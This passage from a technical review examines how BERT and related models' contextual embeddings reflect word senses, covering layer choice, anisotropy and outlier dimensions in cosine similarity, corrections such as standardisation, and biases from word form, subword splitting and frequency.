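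Much of the disagreement is about what counts as separating related from unrelated senses. On average, BERT places homonymous meanings farther apart than polysemous ones, at least when the context is rich enough. Deciding whether a given pair is homonymous or polysemous is much harder. In 2020, Haber and Poesio trained classifiers on this task, using 71 polysemous pairs and 15 homonymous ones. Always answering "polysemous" would be right 82.5% of the time. A classifier that used human similarity ratings was right 98.8% of the time, but none that used embeddings beat the 82.5% baseline. A difference in averages isn't enough to classify individual pairs when the two groups' cosines overlap.

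Other work also points to a difference of degree. People consistently recognise polysemous words faster than unambiguous ones, while results for homonyms are mixed. Wilson and Marantz (2022) start from this finding in *Contextual Embeddings Can Distinguish Homonymy from Polysemy in a Human-Like Way* and, as their title indicates, conclude that the embeddings can tell the two apart. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024), a philosophical analysis, argues that a transformer handles both in the same way. It starts from one vector for the word and modifies it according to context, whether the word's senses are unrelated, as with "bank", or closely related. This is a plausible account of polysemy, but it is less obviously right for homonymy, where the meanings have no common core to modify. If the analysis is correct, nothing in the architecture distinguishes unrelated meanings from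 related ones, and any gap between homonyms and polysemous words must come from how differently the words are used in the training text.

Sense frequency could also affect the comparison. If one meaning of a word is much more frequent than the other, the word's embedding may lean towards that meaning when the context is weak. *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words* aims to find words that range from clearly polysemous to clearly homonymous but whose senses are about equally frequent, and it assesses its ratings against BERT. Trott and Bergen also collected ratings of how dominant each sense is for the RAW-C words, so a reanalysis could check whether sense frequency explains some of the models' errors.

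## Which layers match human ratings, and how cosine similarity can mislead

The choice of layer affects how well a model matches human ratings, as Haber and Poesio found when they changed layers. Researchers usually choose a layer by testing every one in turn.

### How to draw a layer profile

A layer profile is a plot of a model's correlation with human ratings at each layer. To draw one, the researcher correlates cosines with ratings at every layer, which gives 13 points for BERT-base, counting the input layer.

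Only the layer changes from point to point in a profile, so the profile can show at which layer cosine similarity best matches the ratings. A low point doesn't prove that the vectors at that layer contain less information about meaning, because cosine similarity may not reflect that information.

### Early, middle or late layers

In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) compared the layers of BERT and four other models with human ratings of 4,917 pairs of different words, rated out of context. They represented each word by averaging its contextual embeddings from several sentences. BERT-base matched the ratings best in layers 0 to 3, and the correlation fell sharply after that.

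The best layer depended on how many sentences went into the average. On a set of rated verb pairs, it was layer 1 with a total of 10,000 sentences, or about five per word, and layer 4 with 500,000. On another set, the best layer of the 24-layer BERT moved from 1 to 15 as the total grew from 100,000 to a million. Bommasani and colleagues infer that vectors in later layers vary more from sentence to sentence, so a stable average requires more sentences.

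Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, had measured this variation directly. The self-similarity of a word is the average cosine between all pairs of its $n$ uses:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(x_j, x_k)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th use. The number means little without a baseline. A self-similarity of 0.95 is high if two random words have a cosine near 0, but if random words average 0.99, the uses of this word are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine of random words at the same layer. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the adjusted self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones.

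Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they aren't polysemous in the way "bat" is. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's vectors vary more because of the variety of its contexts than because of the number of its senses. Distance between vectors can therefore be misleading as a measure of difference in sense, since two uses of "bat" with the same meaning may be far apart in a late layer only because their sentences differ. On average, a single fixed vector per word could account for less than 5% of the variance in the word's contextual embeddings.

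Averaging also mixes a word's senses. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, avoided this by giving each word several vectors. They took up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus, grouped the word's vectors into clusters and kept the centre of each cluster. They measured the similarity of two words as the cosine between their closest centres. For example, most uses of "asylum" are about political refuge, but a smaller cluster is about psychiatric institutions, which is the one to compare with "madhouse".

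With this method, the correlations followed a different pattern across the layers of BERT-base. Correlations with ratings of similarity peaked in the eighth to tenth layers (Chronis and Erk number the layers from 0 to 11, so their layer 7 is the eighth). They reached 0.608 on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs on which Bommasani and colleagues got at most 0.513 with BERT-base. Correlations with ratings of relatedness peaked in the final layer. "Car" and "gasoline" are closely related but not similar, since people don't use one word in place of the other.

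The peaks are not sharp. On one similarity set, the correlation was 0.826 in the tenth layer and 0.825 in the final one. But other evidence also points to the middle layers for similarity. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) tested how often a word's nearest neighbour was a synonym. In BERT, the rate rose up to layer 8 and then tended to fall, while in ELMo it fell steadily from the lowest layer up.

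None of these profiles compares senses of the same word. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) comes closer by testing 14 transformers on dictionary senses. For each layer, it computed the mean vector of every sense in SemCor and assigned new uses of a word to whichever of that word's senses had the nearest mean. In the 24-layer BERT, the F1 score rose from 58 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, then rose more slowly to 75 in layers 22 and 23 and dropped to 72 in the last. The final layer was not the best in any of the 14 models, and the second-to-last layer was the best in five of the six versions of BERT.

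Lower layers, such as layer 5 or 7 in the two versions of BERT-base, did better when the candidates were the senses of all words in the dictionary. One reason is that lower layers contain more information about a word's spelling, which helps to pick out the right word but can't separate two senses of "bat".

| Study | What it compares | Vectors per word or sense | Best layers of BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
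| Bommasani and colleagues | Different words, rated | One mean | 0–3 |
| Chronis and Erk, similarity | Different words, rated | Several cluster centres | 8–10 |
| Chronis and Erk, relatedness | Different words, rated | Several cluster centres | 12 |
| *LMMS Reloaded*, senses of one word | Uses and dictionary senses | One mean per sense | 11 |
| *LMMS Reloaded*, all senses | Uses and dictionary senses | One mean per sense | 5 or 7 |
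| Li and colleagues | Noun and verb uses, rated | One mean per class | 4–12, about level |

For senses of one word, the most relevant evidence is the plateau in the 138-word test and the *LMMS Reloaded* test of choosing among a single word's senses, where the second-to-last layer did only slightly better than the last. On the standard test sets, the two versions of BERT-base scored 72.9 and 73.5 with the second-to-last layer and 72.1 and 73.5 with the last. The difference between similarity and relatedness could also matter, because people rated relatedness for RAW-C and similarity on Haber and Poesio's slider. If the split carries over to senses, different layers of the same model should best match the two datasets.

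### Each coordinate's share of the cosine

All of these profiles rely on cosine, and cosine behaves oddly in transformers. In many layers, the vectors of two random words point in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh called this anisotropy and measured it as the expected cosine of two randomly chosen words, which one can estimate from $n$ random pairs:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \cos(x, y)$$

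If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, $A$ would be 0. In the final layer of GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that it was almost 1.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates are responsible. The cosine is a sum with one term for each of the $d$ coordinates, so it splits into contributions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i(u,v), \qquad c_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

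Let $C_i$ be the average of $c_i$ over the random pairs. Averaging preserves sums, so the $C_i$ add up to $A$, and coordinate $i$ contributes a share $C_i / A$ of the expected cosine. If all 768 coordinates of BERT-base contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

An invented example with three coordinates shows what happens when one of them has extreme values. Suppose a model gives three uses of "bat" these vectors:

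- fruit bat: (10, 2, 1)
- vampire bat: (3, 1, 2)
- baseball bat: (10, −1, −2)

The second and third coordinates follow the sense, and the first has nothing to do with it. The cosines are

$$\cos(\text{fruit}, \text{vampire}) = \frac{30 + 2 + 2}{\sqrt{105}\,\sqrt{14}} = 0.887, \qquad \cos(\text{fruit}, \text{baseball}) = \frac{100 - 2 - 2}{\sqrt{105}\,\sqrt{105}} = 0.914$$

so the fruit bat appears closer to the baseball bat than to the vampire bat. The first coordinate contributes 0.78 of the first cosine. In the second, it contributes 0.95, and the other two together take away 0.04. Without the first coordinate, the cosines would be 0.8 and −0.8.

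The order is wrong because the first coordinate varies. If the vampire bat also had a 10 there, its cosine with the fruit bat would be 0.990 and the order would be right, although both cosines would still be above 0.9. A large coordinate with the same value in every vector pushes all cosines towards 1 but barely lowers a Spearman correlation.

### One dimension out of 768

Timkey and van Schijndel tested for both effects in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet. They drew 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and computed each dimension's share of the expected cosine at every layer. They then removed the dimension with the largest share, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the original ones. The square of that correlation, $r^2$, is the proportion of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions explain. It is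 close to 1 if the removed dimension only added a constant, and close to 0 if it determined which pairs looked similar.

| Model and layer | Expected cosine | Share of the largest dimension | $r^2$, one dimension removed | $r^2$, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
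| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

In BERT's layer 11, one of the 768 dimensions contributes 0.45 of the expected cosine of 0.51. Cosines computed with and without that dimension have a correlation of only 0.21 ($r^2$ = 0.046). The effect is weaker in lower layers but still present, with $r^2$ falling from 0.89 in layer 1 to 0.46 in layer 4. No single dimension matters much in Word2Vec, which produces static embeddings.

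Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that one to five dimensions dominate cosine similarity in these models. They call these rogue dimensions, though the more common name is outlier dimensions. The evidence for one to three is stronger than for five, because the published values for removing three dimensions and removing five are identical in every transformer layer, probably because of a copying error.

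The outlier dimensions that dominate cosine similarity have less influence on the models' predictions than on cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities of words changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the outlier dimensions barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

Outlier dimensions may still have a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traced those in the last layer of many newer models to a simple strategy of predicting frequent words. The other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word is needed. A dimension that helps a model predict "the" can still distort a comparison of two senses.

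### Correcting the vectors

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections. The most successful was standardisation, which takes a large sample of vectors, computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each coordinate and replaces every value $x_i$ by

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Every coordinate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so none can dominate because of its scale. A simpler correction only subtracts the mean. In the example of the three bats, suppose the first coordinate has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 over a large corpus, and the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

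| Vectors | Fruit bat and vampire bat | Fruit bat and baseball bat |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Mean subtracted | −0.37 | 0.00 |
| Standardised | 0.57 | −0.71 |

Subtracting the mean moves the cosines away from 1 but leaves them in the wrong order, because the first coordinate still varies more than the others. Standardisation corrects the order. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where outlier dimensions have exceptionally high variance.

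The third correction subtracts the mean and then removes the top few principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Each is usually a mixture of many coordinates. The convention is to remove one component for every hundred dimensions, or seven for a vector of 768. This worked in most layers but not in the final ones of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the result depended heavily on how many components were removed. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which studies tests of bias in embeddings, argues that this method discards information and needs a different setting for each model. It proposes whitening instead, which rescales the whole space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

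The fourth is to rank the 768 coordinates within each vector and correlate the two lists of ranks, instead of taking the cosine. An extreme value then counts only as the top or bottom rank. This is a Spearman correlation, separate from the one used to compare the model with human ratings. It needs no corpus statistics, but it often did less well than standardisation. It also needs many coordinates, so it would fail on the three bats, where the misleading coordinate is one of only three.

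To test whether the corrections helped, Timkey and van Schijndel used the same four collections of ratings as Bommasani and colleagues, keeping the 4,577 word pairs that had enough sentences. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and measured each layer's correlation with the human ratings again. Standardisation raised the correlation in nearly every layer of all four models, but not in the early layers of BERT. The decline in the late layers largely disappeared, and after correction they matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better.

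They also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five largest dimensions. In every layer of every model, the expected cosine between random words was then at most 0.25, and uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words. So late layers still encode which word they represent, and much of their apparent context-specificity came from a few dimensions.

A best layer of 0 to 3 in the earlier profiles could therefore reflect outlier dimensions distorting cosine similarity in the higher layers. But Chronis and Erk's clustering raised the late layers' scores without correcting for outliers, so outliers are not the only cause of the decline. Averaging different uses of a word together is probably another.

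### What carries over to ratings of senses

Timkey and van Schijndel used ratings of pairs of different words, such as "cat" and "lion", with a single averaged vector for each word. Sense comparisons involve one word, often in just two sentences. The outlier dimensions may do less harm there, because many of them respond to particular tokens, above all the full stop. A random sample of Wikipedia tokens contains many full stops, so a coordinate that separates them from everything else will have a large effect on the cosines. A test of "bat" compares only uses of "bat", and if the outlier coordinate has nearly the same value for all of them, it narrows the range of the cosines but barely changes their order.

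Published results on senses are consistent with some narrowing of the range of cosines. BERT-base's average cosines in Haber and Poesio's data ran only from 0.82 for homonymous pairs to 0.93 for same-sense pairs. Their vectors, like those of Nair and colleagues, included layer 11, where one dimension contributes most of the expected cosine. Nair and colleagues' classifiers, which could ignore unhelpful coordinates, also did better than cosine. But no published study seems to have repeated the tests on the 138 words, RAW-C or Haber and Poesio's ratings with standardised vectors, so the size of the effect on those results is unknown.

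Standardising the vectors does not always change a conclusion. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) used straight-line distances between RoBERTa's vectors to study the meanings of sentence patterns. The distances were smaller where the theory predicted, and the gap stayed about the same size after standardisation. Standardisation needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, so there is little reason not to report results with and without it.

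### Outlier dimensions in XLM-R and multilingual BERT

In the 138-word study, XLM-R's noun and verb vectors were only 0.004 apart on average. Timkey and van Schijndel did not test this model, but Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) did, in an appendix to *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*. In XLM-R's final layer, the expected cosine between random English words was 0.96, and two dimensions accounted for 99% of that value. The figures for Spanish, Arabic, Turkish, Sundanese and Swahili were almost the same.

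XLM-R's tiny distances are therefore less strange than they look, because even random words in XLM-R have an average cosine distance of only 0.04. Noun and verb uses of the same word are 0.004 apart, about a tenth of that. The equivalent ratio is 18% for BERT (0.122 against 0.66) and 25% for multilingual BERT (0.189 against 0.76). The comparison is rough, since the noun and verb figures come from mean vectors and the random ones from single uses. Even so, dividing by the random-word distance reduces the gap between BERT and XLM-R from a factor of 30 to less than 2.

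This explains the small distances but not why XLM-R ranked the 138 words poorly. To explain the poor ranking, the outlier coordinates would have to vary between words in a way unrelated to meaning, but Rajaee and Pilehvar measured each dimension's average contribution, not how much of the variation it causes. Sentence comparisons offer some indirect evidence. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, averaged the word vectors in each sentence and searched for the sentence's translation by cosine. Dimension 588 alone supplied 0.77 of XLM-R's expected cosine of 0.92 in layer 8. When they removed it, the correct translation stood out much more clearly from the other candidates.

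The two papers disagree about whether multilingual BERT has outlier dimensions. Rajaee and Pilehvar found none, although random words had an expected cosine of about 0.25 in every language. Hämmerl and colleagues found some, including two in layer 8 that together contributed 0.55 of an expected cosine of 0.73. Hämmerl and colleagues studied whole sentences using the version that keeps capital letters, which Li and colleagues also used, while Rajaee and Pilehvar studied words using the lower-case version. In the final layer, which Li and colleagues used, the largest outlier contributed only 0.03 of an expected cosine of 0.61.

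High expected cosines can thus arise without any single extreme coordinate, and then deleting a few coordinates won't help. Rajaee and Pilehvar instead split the vectors into clusters and removed the top components of each. This raised multilingual BERT's Spearman correlation with human similarity ratings of English sentence pairs from 0.61 to 0.72.

### Disputes about anisotropy

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) disputes that anisotropy is the problem, arguing that the expected cosine doesn't measure isotropy. By the usual mathematical definition, vectors are isotropic if they spread equally in every direction around their mean. A perfectly round cloud of vectors far from the origin meets this definition, yet any two vectors in it have a cosine near 1. The paper concludes that when subtracting the mean improves a similarity test, the improvement probably has nothing to do with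 isotropy. The objection is right about terminology, but a cosine measured from the origin is misleading whichever definition of isotropy is used.

*PromptBERT* (2022) objects on more practical grounds that averaged input-layer vectors from BERT and RoBERTa measure sentence similarity better than averaged final-layer vectors. The drop in performance did not correspond to how anisotropic the sentence vectors were. This fits the distinction between a constant and a varying coordinate, since the average cosine of random pairs is a poor guide to how well cosines rank pairs by similarity. The final layer may still be worse for sentence similarity for reasons that rescaling cannot fix.

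The cause of anisotropy is also unsettled. Some researchers trace it to word frequency, others to the vectors that encode a word's position. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found it in nearly all the transformers it examined, including some trained on data other than text, and argues that it comes from the way transformers weight information from other words. Newer language models have it too. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama that other researchers had retrained. Llama normally uses only the words to the left, but the retrained versions also use those to the right. That change alone raised the average similarity of random words in every layer.

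## The effect of a word's spelling and inflection

A transformer first looks up each token's vector in a table, where the entry depends only on the token's spelling. "Plane" and "planes" have different entries, but "plane" has the same entry whether it means an aircraft or a geometric surface. Each layer then adds information from the context to the vector from the layer below, so traces of the initial vector can remain in the top layer.

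Embeddings tend to group by spelling or inflection, which researchers call word-form bias. As a result, uses with the same meaning but different inflections look too far apart, and uses with different meanings but the same form look too close together. If two senses differ in their usual inflection, a difference in form can also be mistaken for a difference in meaning. For example, "arms" in the sense of weapons is always plural, whereas a limb can be an "arm" or one of two "arms". Vectors that encoded only the final "s" would partly separate weapons from limbs, and this could be mistaken for evidence that the model distinguishes the two meanings.

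### The size of the effect on cosine

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, estimated how much the cosine rises when a word has the same form in both sentences. They used sentence pairs from WiC, the dataset of yes/no labels, in which a word can appear as "carry" in one sentence and "carries" in the other. They used a regression to predict BERT's cosine from the word's frequency, its number of WordNet senses and whether its form was the same. A shared form raised the cosine by 0.059 for pairs with the same meaning and by 0.045 for pairs with different meanings.

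For a word with eight senses and 100,000 occurrences in BERT's training text, the published coefficients predict these cosines:

| | Same form | Different forms |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Different meanings | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Two uses of a word with different meanings but the same form have a slightly higher cosine similarity than two uses with the same meaning but different forms, so ranking by cosine puts the pairs in the wrong order. For words ten times as frequent, the two kinds of pair score about the same.

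### Clusters that follow word forms

In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) investigated why BERT had done worse than static embeddings in a 2020 competition to detect words whose meaning had changed. They used the competition's English and German word usage graphs, which contain uses of each word from an older and a newer period, grouped into senses based on human ratings.

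Laicher and colleagues ran each sentence through a BERT model for its language and took the target word's vector from one layer, or the average over several layers. They then grouped each word's vectors with a clustering algorithm that starts with every use in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger loses the least information. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and kept the one whose clusters were most compact and best separated.

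To find out what the clusters reflected, they compared them with the human senses and with a grouping by word form, in which two uses belong together only if the target word is the same string of letters. Their measure was the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of uses that both groupings put together and corrects for chance. If one grouping has groups of sizes $a_i$, the other has groups of sizes $b_j$, and $n_{ij}$ of the $n$ uses are in group $i$ of the first and group $j$ of the second, then

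$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

where $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $m$ uses and $E$ is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and it can be negative.

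Suppose a text has eight uses of "plane", and the algorithm puts all the singulars in one cluster and all the plurals in the other:

| | Aircraft | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 ("plane") | 2 | 2 |
| Cluster 2 ("planes") | 3 | 1 |

The clusters match word form exactly, so the ARI with word form is 1. For meaning, 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 5 pairs are grouped together in both the clusters and the senses. Chance would give 12 × 13 / 28 = 5.57 pairs and the maximum is 12.5, so the ARI is −0.08, which means the clusters match the senses no better than chance.

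The real clusters were not far from this example in the lowest layer:

| Vectors | ARI with word form | ARI with human senses |
|---|---|---|
| English, layer 1 | 0.907 | 0.022 |
| English, layer 12 | 0.389 | 0.116 |
| English, layers 9–12 averaged | 0.334 | 0.150 |
| German, layer 1 | 0.706 | 0.033 |
| German, layer 12 | 0.439 | 0.119 |
| German, layers 9–12 averaged | 0.420 | 0.155 |

Even in the top layer, the clusters followed spelling about three times as closely as they followed meaning. Spelling had a much larger effect than any other factor in the study, including the word's position in the sentence.

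Agreement between human-judged word senses and word form was only 0.017 in English and 0.036 in German. So senses in these data rarely have their own inflections, and form acts mainly as noise. Form could still be mistaken for meaning in individual words like "arm".

The German figures probably understate the effect of spelling. "Ackergerät" (farm equipment) used to be spelled "Ackergeräth", and BERT's clusters separated the old spelling from the new one. But the word-form grouping puts inflected forms of the old spelling, such as "Ackergeräthe" and "Ackergeräthes", in separate groups. A clustering by old and new spelling therefore gets a low score for word form, although it depends entirely on spelling.

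Besides word form, the clustering algorithm may also explain the low agreement with human senses. It always produced at least two clusters, and when a word's uses all have one sense, any such split has an ARI of exactly 0.

### Replacing the word with its lemma

Laicher and colleagues tried two remedies. One lemmatises the whole sentence, so that "The planes were landing" becomes "the plane be land". The other lemmatises only the target word, giving "The plane were landing". They expected the second to work better because BERT was trained on ordinary text, which fully lemmatised sentences don't resemble.

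The table shows the results for layer 12:

| | Unchanged text | All words replaced | Target word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, ARI with word form | 0.389 | 0.018 | 0.077 |
| English, ARI with human senses | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.158 |
| English, change detection | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.168 |
| German, ARI with word form | 0.439 | 0.056 | 0.150 |
| German, ARI with human senses | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
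| German, change detection | 0.123 | 0.427 | 0.624 |

Change detection measures how well a model ranks words by how much their meaning has changed over time, rather than its agreement with ratings of sense similarity. For each word, the researchers calculated how the older uses and the newer uses were each distributed across the clusters, and measured change as the distance between the two distributions. The score in the table is the Spearman correlation between these distances and the amounts of change derived from senses based on human judgements.

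Replacing the target word raised the German score from 0.123 to 0.624 but lowered the English score slightly. The German gain may be largely specific to historical text. If a spelling disappears between the two periods, clusters that group uses by spelling will make the word appear to have changed meaning, and replacing it with a modern lemma removes this error. Ratings of present-day sentences don't have this problem. Agreement with human senses is closer to what a rating study tests, and replacement improved it by about 0.04 in both languages. When layers 9–12 were averaged, the gain was 0.01 in English and zero in German. Removing most of the influence of word form thus improved the sense clusters only a little.

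A simpler way to detect change is to average the cosine distances between older and newer uses, without clustering them. In Swedish, with layers 1 and 12 averaged, these scores had a correlation of 0.73 with word form. Replacing the target word reduced this correlation to 0.18 and raised agreement with human change scores from 0.28 to 0.60. In English, unchanged text gave the best result of any such measure, 0.571.

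The evidence from WiC is also mixed. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) trained a classifier to decide from the cosine alone whether two uses had the same meaning. Among words that BERT does not split into pieces, its average cosine was 0.62 for pairs with the same form and 0.54 for pairs with different forms. But accuracy was almost equal, at 70% and 69%. Lemma replacement raised it to 73% for the same-form pairs but lowered it to 65% for the different-form pairs, which it should have helped.

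One possible reason is that an inflection can indicate a word's sense. Changing "arms" to "arm", for example, can remove the best clue that a sentence is about weapons.

Lemma replacement has not become standard. Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, left it out to treat eight languages alike, though they consider it a fair choice for German. They also correlated BERT's cosines with human ratings of pairs of uses, and got 0.50 in English, 0.35 in German and 0.22 in Swedish. Word form may be lowering the German and Swedish correlations, because those are the languages in which lemma replacement helped Laicher and colleagues, but Periti and Tahmasebi did not test this.

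### Words in several pieces

Spelling also determines whether a word has its own vector. BERT splits "tomfoolery" into "tom", "fo", "ole" and "ry", none of which has much to do with silliness, so it has to build the meaning from the pieces and their context. Combining the pieces' vectors into one can give unstable similarities, as it did for the two proper names that Haber and Poesio dropped.

Garí Soler and colleagues compared three ways of combining the vectors of a split word's pieces: a plain average, an average weighted by the length of each piece, and the vector of the longest piece alone. The plain average was the best overall, but it didn't solve the main problem, which is that cosines tend to be higher between two split words than between two whole words. In WiC, BERT recognised only 18 of 97 different-meaning pairs in which both uses were split. On a balanced selection of pairs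 with both uses split, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 70% for whole words and 50% for guessing.

They suggest that continuation pieces, such as "ole" and "ry", have similar vectors because they occur in similar positions. But in BERT's input layer, random continuation pieces had an average cosine of 0.46, compared with 0.44 for random whole tokens, so this can't explain much. Another likely factor is that each piece takes in information from its neighbours, and the neighbouring pieces within a split word are the same in every sentence. CharacterBERT, a variant that builds each word's vector from its letters, didn't have the problem and scored 66–67% on both kinds of pair.

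The position of the splits also matters. BERT breaks up the root of "saltshaker" ("salts", "hak", "er") but keeps that of "marinate" ("marina", "te"). In a separate test on pairs of different words, similarities were usually more accurate when the split preserved the roots. That test used a similarity measure computed from WordNet instead of human ratings. The measure's correlation with human ratings of nouns ranged from 0.24 to 0.64 across four datasets.

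A rating study that mixes whole and split words compares cosines on two different scales. Split words also tend to reach their best results in different layers from whole words, so mixing the two can obscure how results vary by layer.

### Frequent words

The frequency of a word form in the training text also affects the cosine. In Zhou and colleagues' regressions, each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine between two of its uses by 0.009 to 0.013, with the number of senses and the word form held constant. For a word 16 times as frequent as another, the cosine is therefore about 0.04 or 0.05 lower, which is roughly the effect of a difference in inflection.

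Differences in meaning do not explain the lower cosines. Zhou and colleagues classified a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, 25% of pairs were above this threshold, but 54% had the same meaning according to the dictionary labels. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset with ratings from 1 to 10, even after the regression controlled for the ratings.

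Frequent words seem to have lower cosines because their vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten uses and computed the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the log of the word's frequency. Frequent words also have more senses, but frequency helped to predict the radius even in a regression that included the number of senses. Their geometric argument shows why a larger ball can lower a word's similarity to some other vector but, as they acknowledge, doesn't explain why a frequent word's uses are less similar to one another.

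Adding frequency to a regression that predicts human ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) instead proposes a correction based on vector length, and reports that the underestimation is worse for pairs with the same meaning. In Zhou and colleagues' data the difference is negligible, with correlations between frequency and cosine of −0.37 for same-meaning pairs and −0.36 for the others.

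Word frequency causes the most trouble in tests that rank different words, such as the test on 138 noun-verb words. Nair and colleagues rescaled the distances separately for each word, which removes most of the effect because all the pairs for a word share its overall frequency. But a word's senses can still differ in frequency.

### Changing the word and keeping the sentence

The studies so far compare one word in different sentences. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (Periti, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024) instead compares different words in the same sentence. It takes about 4,650 sentences from SemCor and replaces the target word with a synonym, an antonym, a more general term or a random word, so that a cat purring loudly might become a chair purring loudly. It measures the cosine distance between the original word's vector and the replacement's. This distance would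 be small for every kind of replacement if context determined the vectors, and large if the word itself did.

Because typical distances differ from layer to layer, they divided each distance by the average for random replacements at the same layer, so 1 means as far from the original as a random word. Synonyms of nouns, adjectives and adverbs were at 0.6–0.8 in the first layer and 0.5–0.6 in the last layers. Synonyms of verbs fell from about 0.9 to 0.6–0.7. Context therefore brings the vectors closer together in later layers, but a synonym in an identical sentence is still at least half as far from the original as a random word is.

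For random replacements, the distance stayed about the same in all layers, and Periti and colleagues conclude that context has little or no effect on a word that doesn't fit. The division makes this result almost inevitable, since it sets the average for random words to 1 in every layer. They report the same conclusions when they divide instead by the distance to a token from outside the vocabulary, which is better evidence.

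A model that depends on the word itself can still do well on WiC, because context is nearly enough to solve it. *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets* (2021) tested BERT on various datasets with only the target word or only the context, and on WiC it did almost as well with the context alone as with both.

### Which rating studies hold the form constant

The studies that compare embeddings with human judgements differ in how well they control word form:

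| Study | Is the word's form constant? | What else differs between the uses |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | Part of speech and the whole sentence |
| Nair and colleagues | No control described | The whole sentence |
| Word usage graphs | No | The whole sentence, often the historical period |
| WiC | Only in some pairs | The whole sentence |
| Haber and Poesio | Yes | Everything after the target word |
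| Trott and Bergen | Yes | Usually one word |

Li and colleagues mention word form as a source of noise, but their noun and verb averages contain different forms of the word. Their GloVe baseline can rank the words only because of these differences in form. The mean vectors of Nair and colleagues could have a similar problem. If one sense of a word is mostly plural in SemCor, its mean vector moves towards the plural, and the distance between senses grows for a reason unrelated to meaning.

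In a form-controlled test, the target word is the same string in every sentence. Trott and Bergen built RAW-C this way. In their four sentences containing "bat", every use of the word starts from the same entry in the embedding table, so any distance between the uses must come from the rest of the sentence. For models that use only the words to the left, the informative word also has to come before the target. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested such models on RAW-C and kept only the nouns, because the verbs get their meaning from the words that follow, as in "broke the promise".

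Sentence pairs are harder to control in languages with more inflection. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, built a similar set of 812 sentence pairs for 102 Spanish nouns, such as "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil). The noun keeps its form, but 187 pairs differ in more than the modifier, because a different modifier can require a different preposition or article. Eight of the nouns also change grammatical gender with their meaning.

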